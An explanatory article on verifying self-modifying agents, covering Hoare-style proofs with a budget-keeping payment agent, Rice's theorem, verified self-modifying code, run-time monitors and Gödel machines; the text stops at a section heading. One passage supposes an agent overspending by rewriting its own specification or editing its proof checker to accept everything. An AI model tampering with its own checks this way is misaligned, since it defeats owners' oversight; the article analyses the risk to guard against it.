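# Program verification for self-modifying agents and its place in agent-design research

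## What does program verification prove, and what changes when a program can rewrite itself?

Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must never do. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, and a second program usually checks the proof line by line. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces the idea to papers by Alan Turing (1949), Robert Floyd (1967) and C. A. R. Hoare (1969).

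A verification proof applies to one particular program text, but some programs can change their own. An agent (here, a program that chooses and takes actions on someone's behalf) may be able to edit its source code, retrain the parts of itself that it learned from data, or write a new program to take over its work. Researchers who study how to design highly capable agents disagree about whether proofs can still apply after such changes, and whether they need to. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called verification crucial in their 2014 technical agenda but left it out of the work they proposed.

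### Proving a payment step

Take an agent that pays bills for its owner. It keeps two non-negative whole numbers, spent and budget, and runs the following step whenever a bill for some amount arrives (the sign := means "becomes"):

```
if spent + amount ≤ budget then
    spent := spent + amount
    send(amount)
```

The owner wants spent ≤ budget to stay true. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare wrote requirements of this kind as P {Q} R, which means that if the precondition P is true before the program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when Q finishes. For the payment step, P and R are both the assertion spent ≤ budget. An assertion that a piece of code preserves in this way is called an invariant of that code.

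The proof has two cases, like Dijkstra's proof for a very similar fragment in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). If the test fails, the step changes nothing, so spent ≤ budget still holds. If the test succeeds, the step assigns a new value to spent. Under Hoare's axiom of assignment, an assertion about a variable holds after an assignment if it held beforehand with the new value in place of the variable. Replacing spent with spent + amount turns "spent ≤ budget" into "spent + amount ≤ budget", which is the condition the test has just confirmed. Sending the money changes neither spent nor budget, so the step preserves the invariant in both cases. The invariant is true at the start, when spent is 0, and each pass preserves it, so by Hoare's rule for loops it holds after any number of payments.

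This argument holds for a bill of any size from any sender, whereas testing the step on a thousand bills shows only how it handles those thousand. Dijkstra gave the example of a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that this is slightly too strong, since trying every input is a proof when a function has finitely many. On a toy computer limited to the numbers 0 to 3, the payment step has 64 combinations of spent, budget and amount, which a person could check by hand. With 64-bit numbers there are 2¹⁹² combinations, far too many to try.

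The theorem is also narrower than it looks. A step that refuses every bill preserves spent ≤ budget, and so does a step that raises the budget whenever a large bill comes in. To rule out both, the owner would have to add to the specification that the step pays affordable bills and leaves budget unchanged. The owner also cares about money that has left the account, while spent is an entry in the agent's memory, so the specification needs a second invariant that the total sent never exceeds spent. This is why the code records a payment before sending it. A crash between the two lines then leaves the record too high, which is a harmless error. Finally, Hoare's notation carries the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates", so a step that never terminates satisfies any postcondition.

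### What the proof takes on trust

The argument above assumed ordinary arithmetic, but computer arithmetic differs when a sum is too large for the machine to represent. Hoare listed three ways a machine may handle such a sum. It may never complete the operation, return the largest number it has, or wrap around, so that the largest number plus 1 is 0. Wrap-around breaks the payment step. Suppose that on the toy computer, where the largest number is 3, budget and spent are both 2 and a bill for 2 arrives. The sum 2 + 2 wraps to 0, the test 0 ≤ 2 succeeds, and the agent records spent as 0 and sends the money. Spent ≤ budget still holds, even though the agent has now sent 4 out of a budget of 2.

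Writing the test as amount ≤ budget − spent prevents the overflow. The invariant guarantees that budget − spent is never negative, and any bill that passes the test leaves a total no larger than budget, which the machine can represent. Under Hoare's rules, a programmer who keeps the original test must state as a precondition that no overflow occurs.

A proof means something only if the program that checks it, the logic, the model of the hardware, and the specification are all correct. Together, these form the proof's trusted base. Hoare included the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) among the things that would need their own proofs, and thought that even then confidence would be limited by "the reliability of the electronics".

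A case from 2026 suggests that the remaining bugs in verified software tend to be in code the proof doesn't cover. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs and checking them by machine. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing what the program has compressed returns the original data. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* then described how an AI agent tried to break the program by running it about 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but it found a crash in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code in the trusted base that every Lean program relies on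 while it runs. The error came from an overflow like the payment agent's. The runtime added 24 to a number close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped around to about 23, and the program reserved 23 bytes for a far larger read.

Lean checks proofs with a small kernel. The project lists four implementations of this kernel, written in three programming languages, so that people don't have to rely on a single checker that might be faulty. Using several implementations could not have caught the runtime error, because the error was not in the kernel.

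### Why no tool can decide every program

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem which implies that no tool can decide, for every program, whether it keeps within budget. The theorem is now usually stated for numbered programs, where φₓ is the function that program x computes. Let P be any set that contains some but not all computable functions. Then no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary x, whether φₓ belongs to P. The theorem applies to what programs compute, not to their text, so it doesn't rule out checking whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, which is easy.

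No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever overspends, because that algorithm could also solve the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable. For any program H, we can build a payment agent that first runs H and then, if H finishes, sends one unit more than its budget. This agent overspends exactly when H finishes, so deciding whether it overspends would also decide whether H finishes.

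Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and much of the pessimism people draw from it comes from overlooking that limit. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and the two-case argument for the payment step is such a method. The theorem also doesn't rule out a proof checker, which decides only whether a given text is a valid proof, not whether a program is safe, and can do so one line at a time. The drawback is that the checker rejects programs that keep within budget if nobody has found a proof for them, along with programs that exceed it.

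### What counts as self-modification

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to the code or other persistent state that determines its later behaviour. Programmers have long used a narrower notion, in which code alters its own machine instructions as it runs. Proofs exist for some code of this kind. For example, Myreen verified a compiler that generates machine code on demand in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*. An agent's changes may be larger, and the agent itself may choose them.

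The payment agent could change itself in several ways. It could edit a line of its payment step, or retrain the neural network it uses to judge which bills are genuine, which changes many learned numbers (the parameters) but no code. It could also write a new payment program, start it, and shut itself down. The program that runs after the change is called the successor.

Formal work tends to describe all of these as building a successor. In the models of *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), an action can include both what the agent does in the world and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow from then on. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) explains that an agent that leaves itself unchanged is choosing its present policy again. Editing one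 line means choosing a successor that differs from the present program by one line. Whether the new text overwrites the old file or goes into a new one makes no difference to a proof. In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes self-modifying agents as agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like repeating tiles. Building a successor is a broader concept than self-modification because the old agent may keep running alongside the new one.

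Retraining also produces a successor, but a proof can remain valid afterward. As long as the network only proposes bills and the payment step checks them against the budget, the invariant still holds after retraining, because the proof doesn't depend on where the amount came from. If the network does the budget check instead, the old proof no longer applies, and a new one would have to be about the network's learned parameters.

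Designers of current systems often decide in advance which parts may change. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) divides the agent's state into a fixed part and a part that changes from step to step. A change persists once the agent has adopted it. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) freezes the base model and allows changes only to a small adapter that steers it and to the harness, the ordinary code around the model.

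### How the proof lapses

If the payment agent can replace its step, it might save time, since most bills are small, by writing a version that pays any bill under 5 without the test. Once it has spent 98 of its 100 limit, paying a bill for 4 takes it over. The old proof is still valid, but the agent no longer runs the program it describes.

When a human programmer makes the change, Hoare's remedy is that a subroutine may always be replaced by another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. The new step needs its own proof that it preserves spent ≤ budget and satisfies the rest of the specification, but the other parts of the argument, such as the starting value and the loop rule, carry over. The version that tests amount ≤ budget − spent has such a proof. An agent that insisted on proofs would never have adopted the version that approves small bills without this test, because that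 version has none.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, doubts that this can work for a general agent. The preprint applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and argues that no algorithm can tell in general, from the fact that a system is safe now, whether it will be safe after its next change. It concludes that a safety certificate can last only for a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. A payment agent that adopts only proved replacements can keep changing its behaviour indefinitely, for example by paying in a different order or negotiating invoices, and still stay within budget, provided the rest of the trusted base works correctly. Gumbau Mezquita does allow for code that arrives with a proof attached, but counts it as a sacrifice of generality.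 This is fair, since the agent must forgo any safe replacement for which it cannot find a proof, but Rice's theorem does not establish how much generality the agent loses.

A replacement can also have a valid proof and fail later. Suppose looking up the budget is slow, so the agent writes a step that reads it once each morning and checks bills against the copy. The proof holds with one extra precondition, that the budget stays the same all day. By noon the agent has spent 40 out of 100, and the owner cuts the budget to 60. A bill for 30 arrives. The agent compares 70 with its copy of 100, pays, and ends up 10 over the limit. The original step would have read the new figure and refused. No code changed between the proof and the failure, so checking the proof again would find nothing wrong. Someone would have to monitor whether the budget had changed. The original step also depends on an assumption,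 that the owner never cuts the budget below what the agent has already spent, and each rewrite may add another.

The remaining danger is a rewrite that changes the checker or the specification. If the agent can edit the files that contain them, it could delete the clause that forbids raising the budget, then submit a step that raises the budget just before each large payment. Even a checker with no bugs would accept this step, because spent ≤ budget would be true after every payment. The agent could also edit the checker to accept everything. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) counts the layer that decides which self-edits to accept as part of the agent's own changing state, so a rewrite may change that layer too.

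Theorists have sometimes excluded part of this danger by assumption. *Model-based Utility Functions* notes that in earlier models the agent changes its own program but runs on hardware it cannot alter. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* instead lets the agent make any modification at any time. According to the paper, this overestimates the agent's powers, but a physical agent with versatile means of acting could usually, in principle, find a way to reprogram itself. The owner of the payment agent can therefore either keep the checker and the specification somewhere the agent cannot write, and hope that the barrier holds, or demand a proof that also covers changes to the checker. The second option faces the Löbian obstacle, which is that an agent reasoning in a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that a successor using the same system reasons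 soundly.

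## Which self-changing programs and self-checking provers have been verified?

Several verified programs write new machine code while they run, and one verified proof checker can replace its own checking procedure. In most cases, people decided beforehand what kinds of change the program could make and proved that all such changes preserve a particular property. The techniques developed from proofs about programs that never change.

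### Fixed programs

seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, is probably the best-known verified program. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that the C code does only what its specification allows. They put the effort at about 20 person-years, tools included, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of C. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. Developers who change the kernel also have to repair the proof.

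CompCert, Xavier Leroy's verified C compiler, comes closer to the subject because its output is new code. Leroy proved that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, the assembly code it produces behaves in a way that the source program permits. He did the proof in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, and the project took several person-years. According to Myreen, most work on compiler verification had concentrated on a few optimising transformations, whereas Leroy covered an optimising compiler from end to end. The theorem assumes that the formal definitions of C and the assembly language are accurate, and that the assembler and linker, which turn the output into a runnable file, work correctly.

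One proof about CompCert covers an unlimited number of output programs that nobody has read. CompCert never runs those programs, though, and they can't alter it.

### Putting the program in the precondition

Hoare's notation P {Q} R treats the program Q as fixed, which is a problem when Q overwrites itself. Touili and Zhangeldinov, who study how to check such programs automatically, give a five-instruction example for x86 processors. The first two instructions set a register to 1. A later instruction overwrites them with a pair that sets the register to 2 and calls the operating system. The program then jumps back to the start and makes a system call on its second pass, although the listing contains none.

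Myreen credits Gerth with the first solution to the problem of verifying self-modifying code. In 1991, Gerth treated everything in memory as data, with no separate notion of code. He tried this on a few small programs in a toy assembly language and doubted that it would scale. In 2007, Cai, Shao and Vaynberg built a logic in Coq for more realistic machine languages, MIPS and 16-bit x86. Their logic divides code into blocks that may overlap in memory and need not always be present, and a proof must show that a block is in place before the program runs it. They verified many small examples, some of which generate code as they run. Myreen points out that their results do not show whether a program terminates and do not account for the processor's instruction cache.

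Myreen's own logic rests on a simpler idea, which fits in one equation:

```
{p} c {q}  =  {p ∗ code c} ∅ {q ∗ code c}
```

Here the braces enclose the assertions, and ∗ can be read as "and". The left side is an ordinary Hoare claim about a program c. The right side is a claim about the empty program ∅, started on a machine whose memory contains c. Because the precondition on the right treats the program text like any other contents of memory, the postcondition can describe different code.

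The instruction cache makes it harder to turn data back into code. A processor keeps copies of instructions it has fetched, so after a program overwrites an instruction, the processor may still run the old copy. A payment agent that had just corrected a payment step could still run the faulty one. Myreen's x86 model allows the cache to be out of date and to refresh any set of addresses before any step. Intel's manual gives a vague rule that self-modifying code is safe if the program jumps after storing the new code. Myreen assumed as little as possible, only that a jump to an address held in a register clears the cache. This assumption is part of the trusted base.

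### A compiler that rewrites its own output

Myreen used this logic to verify a just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code when someone runs it. The input language has only eight instructions, enough to compute a greatest common divisor. One version of the compiler translates the whole input program and then jumps to the resulting machine code.

The other version translates the input program one section at a time. It writes a call back to the compiler at each branch. When execution reaches that call, the compiler translates the missing section and overwrites the call with a direct jump to the new code, so the next pass skips the compiler. The machine code in memory therefore depends on which branches the input program took and in what order.

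The proof still holds after this rewriting because its invariant allows a set of program texts. For the simpler version, the invariant requires memory to hold the translation of the entire input program. For the incremental version, it requires that the compiler be present, that a table record which instructions have been translated and where the translations are, and that every branch site contain either a call to the compiler or a jump to the right address. Overwriting a call with the right jump therefore leaves the site in a permitted form.

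Myreen proved that, given enough memory and an input program that would run to its stop instruction, the machine code always finishes and leaves the stack as the input program's definition requires. The simpler version took 1,231 lines of proof and the incremental one 2,550, on top of about 8,200 lines reused from Myreen's earlier projects. Allowing the output to change as it ran roughly doubled the new work, which was still far less than the effort on seL4. The verified code computed one large greatest common divisor in 0.13 seconds, about as long as a compiled C program took. A small unverified C program loads the verified code and requests executable memory from the operating system.

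Other researchers have tried to automate such proofs. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes an analyser that automatically extracts memory-safety properties from binary programs. The developers proved the analyser correct in Coq and ran it on several of Cai, Shao and Vaynberg's examples.

The most recent work, *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026), is a student competition entry that extends a Rocq-based platform for analysing binaries to code that modifies some of its own instructions. Buzzetti claims that this is the first way to prove arbitrary properties of real self-modifying code with a small trusted base. The worked example is a toy program, and Buzzetti only sketches the proof for a realistic hot patcher, a program that repairs running software. Sixteen years after Myreen's compiler, this kind of verification still takes skilled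 work on small programs.

### New code from someone else

Myreen's compiler writes all of its new code by fixed rules. George Necula's proof-carrying code, published in 1997, lets a host computer check code from a supplier it has no reason to trust. The host publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may touch only its own memory. The supplier writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the program and the proof together. The host derives a logical formula from the program that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy, then checks that the proof proves exactly that formula. If someone alters the program on the way, the host rejects it unless the proof is still valid, in which case the altered program still obeys the policy.

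In this arrangement, the supplier does the hard work, because finding a proof can take a long time while checking one is quick. The host doesn't need to know how the supplier found the proof. A payment agent could accept new payment steps from anyone in the same way, provided each step came with a proof that it preserves spent ≤ budget.

The host still has to trust the program that computes the formula. Andrew Appel's foundational version of the scheme removes that program from the trusted base by requiring proofs that refer directly to the definition of the processor. Chlipala (2008), in *Modular development of certified program verifiers with a proof assistant*, instead proved a verification tool correct in Coq. The tool establishes memory safety for x86 programs compiled from code that uses a certain family of data structures, and its correctness theorem covers the machine's behavior down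 to individual bits. A host with such a tool can check a program directly instead of requiring a proof.

Myreen notes that proof-carrying code and its relatives aimed only to ensure safety properties automatically, whereas his compiler proof establishes full correctness and termination. A proof of safety alone would not rule out the payment step that refuses every bill.

### Replacing a program that is still running

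Dynamic software updating installs a new version of a program without stopping it. The new version inherits the old one's memory, so a proof that it is correct when started afresh doesn't show that it is correct after an update. Suppose the payment agent counts in whole dollars, with spent at 98 and a budget of 100, and the new version counts in cents. The owner sets the new budget to 10,000, but the update leaves spent at 98. The new code is correct, and spent ≤ budget still holds. But the agent has already sent 9,800 cents and can now send up to 9,902 more. The update has broken the other invariant, that the total sent never exceeds spent.

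A proof about the update must therefore also cover the function that converts the old memory into the new, which here has to multiply `spent` by 100. It must cover the moment of the switch too, because the new version can arrive when the program is halfway through a step and some of its invariants are temporarily false.

Christopher Hayden and colleagues (2012) reduced this problem to one about fixed code. They merged the old and new versions into a single program that can switch from one to the other, and ran existing analysis tools on the merged program to check what its users would see before and after the update. They applied this to updates of the Redis database and to several small programs. The method needs both versions, so it has to be repeated for each update and can't check versions nobody has written yet.

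Run-time assurance leaves the changing part of a system unverified. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems, an advanced controller normally drives the machine, and a verified monitor switches to a simple, verified controller when necessary. For example, suppose a cart travels toward a wall at no more than 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2 metres to stop from full speed. If the monitor checks the distance every half second, the cart can travel 1 metre between checks, so the monitor must apply the brakes whenever it measures less than 3 metres to the wall.

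The proof depends on the speed limit, the brakes and the monitor's timing, but assumes nothing about the advanced controller, so the controller's owner could retrain it every night without changing the proof. No other method here allows that much freedom, but it requires a monitor that can measure danger in time and a simple fallback that is safe from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. The payment agent can fall back on refusing a bill, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. The advanced controller must also be unable to alter the monitor, just as the payment agent must be unable to alter its checker.

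### Provers that verify provers

Most of these guarantees depend on a proof assistant. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020) write in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* that the truth of results such as the verification of seL4 rests on the consistency of higher-order logic (HOL) and on the correctness of the programs that implement it. HOL is a logic in which statements can be about functions and properties as well as individual objects. Certain bugs in a proof assistant could let it certify a false theorem about anything, so several researchers have tried to verify the proof assistants.

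Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what self-checking provers can prove about themselves. A consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so anyone verifying a prover must either use stronger assumptions than the prover's own logic or verify a weakened version of the prover.

Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, did both. HOL Light is a proof assistant in which only a kernel of about 400 lines can create theorems, so errors elsewhere can't produce false ones. Harrison modelled the kernel in HOL Light itself and proved two results:

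- HOL with an added axiom, which he calls I, proves that ordinary HOL is consistent.
- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

The axiom of infinity states that the logic's basic type of individuals has infinitely many members. Without it, one can interpret that type as a set with a single member. Every type built from finite sets and functions between them is then finite, and they all fit inside one infinite set, which ordinary HOL can prove exists. With the axiom, the interpretation needs the natural numbers, the set of all their subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on without end. HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to hold them all. Axiom I provides one by asserting that there is a size ι, larger than the set of natural numbers, such that 2^κ is smaller than ι whenever κ is. Standard set theory proves that such a size exists, so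 the axiom is uncontroversial.

Harrison argues that the result without the axiom of infinity already covers most practical worries. Nearly all the implementation bugs in this family of provers had involved renaming variables, and they led to contradictions with or without the axiom. In HOL, two variables with the same name but different types are distinct. For example, a function might take a truth value x, ignore it, and return another variable x whose type is still open. If a prover substitutes "truth value" for the open type without renaming either variable, the two variables merge and the function returns its argument. A prover with this bug could prove that any two truth values are equal. HOL Light's kernel detects the clash and renames a variable, and Harrison proved that its fairly complicated renaming procedure is correct.

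His model left out the rules for defining new constants and types and simplified some features of OCaml, the language of the kernel. One real gap he knew of was that OCaml let programs alter text strings after creating them, which weakened the protection around the kernel's data. HOL Light might also have "proved" its own correctness through a bug. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug never seen elsewhere would appear in just this proof, and he noted that a different prover, Isabelle/HOL, could check HOL Light's proof logs.

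Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, added the missing rules for definitions and replaced the extra axiom with an explicit assumption. Their theorems about full HOL assume, in effect, that there is a universe of sets that obeys Zermelo's axioms and contains an infinite set. Their prover, HOL4, can prove that such a universe exists if it doesn't have to contain an infinite set, so they too prove that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent, without needing the assumption. The assumption serves much the same purpose as Harrison's axiom, but it appears only in the theorems that need it and leaves the prover's logic unchanged.

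To connect the logic to a running program, they then wrote the kernel's functions in HOL, closely following HOL Light's original code, and proved that any theorem these functions return has a proof in the formal logic. An automatic tool translated the functions into CakeML, a programming language with a formal definition, and proved each translation faithful. This result covered only the kernel. Candle (2022) later extended the guarantee to a complete clone of HOL Light, down to its machine code.

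Kumar and colleagues suggested that the verified kernel might one day check the proof of its own correctness. A successful check, alongside a short and readable implementation, would be strong evidence that the kernel is correct. They didn't claim it would be conclusive, because a faulty prover might accept a flawed proof of its own correctness.

Isabelle/HOL poses a further difficulty because its users can give an existing constant additional definitions for new types, so a later definition can change what an earlier constant means. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach proved that the logic stays consistent if no two definitions overlap and unfolding definitions always terminates. While formalizing an earlier pen-and-paper proof in HOL4, they found two fixable mistakes in it. For full HOL, they needed the same kind of set-theoretic assumption as Kumar and colleagues. They left the verification of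 an algorithm that checks the two conditions for future work.

### Milawa, a prover that replaces its checker

In all of these HOL provers, the kernel stays the same while the prover runs. Jared Davis's Milawa instead lets the user replace the proof checker during a run. It starts with a small checker that accepts only proofs written out in primitive steps. The user can then define a new checker that accepts larger steps, and give the old checker a proof that whenever the new one accepts a proof of a formula, a primitive proof of that formula exists. Once the old checker accepts this proof, Milawa switches to the new checker, and the user can repeat the process with a more capable one.

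Milawa is a program that installs a successor to part of itself, its proof checker, after checking a proof about that successor. The new checker makes proofs shorter, but it can't prove any formula that the original couldn't have proved given enough time and memory. Davis, not Milawa, designed the checkers.

Myreen and Davis later verified Milawa using a separate prover, HOL4. According to Kumar and colleagues, they proved that the machine code running Milawa will print only theorems that are true under the semantics of Milawa's logic. The proof did not need Harrison's axiom or the assumption about a universe of sets, because Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL and can be interpreted directly in it.

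### Languages that quote themselves

A prover that reasons about its own text needs a way to quote expressions. In *On the Semantics of ReFLect*, Melham, Cohn and Childs (2013) examined a language that can quote expressions and also evaluate a quotation, turning it back into what it means. Intel engineers used the language for hardware verification and wanted to use it both to write programs and to prove things about them. Melham and colleagues showed that any conventional higher-order logic built on ReFLect would be inconsistent, because unrestricted quotation lets one write an expression Γ that equals "the quotation of Γ evaluates to false", which is the liar paradox.

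Their proposed repair labels each quotation with the type of the expression inside it, which prevents a function from being applied to its own quotation. But some ordinary functions for taking expressions apart then no longer fit the language's simple type system. *HOL Light QE* (Carette, Farmer and Laskowski, 2018) keeps a single type for quotations and instead bans quoting any expression that contains the evaluation operation. This also blocks the paradox, but replacing a variable with a value can then require a small proof.

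Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a reflection principle in HOL that lets the logic use results proved in a model of itself. The principle requires assuming that a sufficiently large type exists.

### Who chooses the new code

The results differ in how much freedom the changing program has and in what it contributes to the proof.

| Work | Who chooses the new code? | Is the property fixed in advance? | Does the changing program do any proving? |
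|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Its developers | Yes | No |
| CompCert | The compiler, by fixed rules | Yes | No |
| Cai, Shao and Vaynberg's examples | The programmer, before the program runs | Yes | No |
| Myreen's compiler | The compiler, by fixed rules, from the user's input | Yes | No |
| Buzzetti's toy program | The programmer | Yes, by whoever writes the proof | No |
| Proof-carrying code | An outside supplier | Yes, by the host | The host checks proofs but doesn't search for them |
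| Dynamic updating | The developers | Yes, for each update | No |
| Run-time assurance | Anyone, including a learning algorithm | Yes | No, the monitor only checks measurements |
| HOL kernels of Harrison and Kumar and colleagues | Nobody, since the kernel stays the same | Yes | It checks users' proofs, but none about a replacement |
| Milawa | The user | Yes | It checks proofs about its next checker, under the user's direction |

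No entry describes an open-ended reasoner that designs its own replacement. Such a program would have to decide that a change was worth making, write the new code, work out what needed proving about it, and find the proof. Proof-carrying code partly supports this, because the proof can come from any source. An agent could act as its own supplier, searching for better payment steps and submitting each one to a fixed checker with a fixed policy. Existing methods can do the checking, and the search might use any technique.

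These results offer much less when the replacement includes the part that reasons. Milawa could replace its checker because each new checker was limited to theorems the original could prove, and because a person had already worked out why the change was worthwhile. A reasoner facing unforeseen problems would want a successor whose conclusions it could trust without rederiving them, and it would need grounds for that trust before it knew what the conclusions were.

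## How would an agent work that rewrites itself only after finding a proof?

A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber set out the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. It is probably the best-known scheme for proof-gated self-modification, in which an agent adopts a rewrite only once it has a proof that the rewrite is acceptable. A Gödel machine would choose the changes, write the new code and find the proofs itself, whereas Milawa's user designs each new checker.

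### The parts of the machine

The initial software has two parts that run side by side. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing method, however poor. The proof searcher looks for improvements to all of the software, itself included. The machine's goal is a utility function, a formula that gives each situation a number. Schmidhuber's usual choice is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

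```
u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]
```

In this formula, s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the end of the machine's lifetime. E_μ is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by μ, a probability distribution that describes how the environment behaves.

The searcher starts from axioms, statements that it may use without proof. They cover:

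- the hardware, for example that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by 1 each cycle unless the program jumps elsewhere
- rewards and costs, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1
- whatever the designers know about how the environment responds to the machine's outputs
- the initial contents of memory, including the machine's own code
- the utility function
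- ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols.

Schmidhuber points out that some programs can print their own text, so a program can contain a full description of itself without circularity.

The searcher runs short programs that write proofs. It gives each program w a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs, and works in phases. In phase i it runs every program with P(w) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, so each phase doubles each program's time limit and adds longer programs. The programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or recording the current contents of part of the memory. As long as these instructions work correctly, every proof is valid and the machine needs no separate checker.

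If some program w can write the required proof in f steps, the searcher will find the proof after roughly f / P(w) steps, where P(w) is the probability of w. With ten possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the search could take 10²⁰ times as long as running the right program directly. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite its searcher to remove such delays, but the original searcher has to find the first such rewrite at its original speed.

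### One rewrite, step by step

Suppose the payment agent is a Gödel machine that earns a reward of 1 for each bill it pays. Its budget covers all its bills, but it will run for only 1,000,000 cycles, which is too few to pay them all. Paying a bill takes 50 cycles, but the agent spends half its cycles searching for proofs, so it pays one bill every 100 cycles. Its axioms state that the bank accepts at most one payment every 50 cycles and that installing a rewrite takes at least 1,000 cycles.

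One of the proof-writing programs now produces a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls a switchprog. This one takes exactly 1,000 cycles to install, deletes the proof searcher and gives every cycle to paying bills. The agent will run it only if a particular bit in memory, the switchbit, changes from 0 to 1. For that to happen, the program has to prove the target theorem:

```
u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ]  >  u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]
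```

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future, because checking and switching take time. The left side is the expected reward if the agent runs the candidate at t₁. The right side is the expected reward if it carries on as before, which includes searching for other rewrites.

Let t₁ be cycle 200,000. Switching then leaves 799,000 cycles after installation, enough to pay 15,980 bills, whereas never switching would allow only 8,000. The proof must also cover the possibility that the agent finds a better rewrite later. If the agent waits d more cycles, it pays d/100 bills while waiting. Whatever rewrite it then installs, it can pay at most (799,000 − d)/50 more. The total is at most 15,980 − d/100, so every 100 cycles of delay lower the maximum by one bill. Switching at t₁ is therefore better than any alternative, which proves the target theorem.

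An instruction called check tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of the target theorem and whether t₁ is still far enough away. If both conditions hold, it sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and transfers control to the switchprog, which overwrites the old software. If too little time remains, check leaves the bit at 0 and the search continues.

The agent has now deleted the mechanism that required proofs. Schmidhuber allows for this in environments he calls uninteresting, where endlessly repeating one action earns the most reward. In many other cases, he expects the machine to keep its proof searcher and speed up parts of it.

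### What "globally optimal" means

By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, running a rewrite adopted in this way now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later. The theorem holds for any utility function that can be written formally, assuming the axioms are consistent. The proof takes only a few lines, because the option of waiting already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. A Gödel machine therefore can't adopt a small improvement when its axioms imply that it would do better to wait for a large one.

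This optimality is narrower than the name suggests. The theorem measures utility by the function the machine has at the time and relies on the axioms its designers supplied. It also compares the candidate only with rewrites that this particular searcher would reach, which excludes a far better payment program that the searcher would never find.

The machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only if the change scores better by the old function. It can't switch to a new function just because the new one gives large rewards for nothing.

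A proof of the target theorem also has to account for everything that happens after the switch, including later rewrites by the new program. Schmidhuber considers this one of the main strengths of the design, since a single proof covers rewrites of rewrites at every level. This requirement also makes the proof much harder to find. If the new program keeps a proof searcher, the old program has to reason about which proofs the new one will accept, and may run into the Löbian obstacle.

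### Useful rewrites that the machine would miss

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms of this kind leaves some true statements about arithmetic unprovable. The machine will never adopt a rewrite whose benefit depends on such a statement. The machine will also miss rewrites whose proofs are too long to find in the time and memory available.

Schmidhuber argues that the limits of proof shouldn't worry us, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". Humans can't find a proof in such cases either, but they routinely improve software without one, by trying a change, measuring the result and keeping what works. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm did something similar, undoing self-modifications that had not led to faster gains in reward. A Gödel machine can use test results as observations in a proof, but only if its axioms specify what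 those results imply about the future.

He has a better answer to the worry that almost nothing will be provable. The machine only has to show which side of the target theorem is larger, without calculating either one. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the brief time it takes to install, whatever the exact utilities are. He adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life deals with a limited number of events.

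### Valid proofs from false axioms

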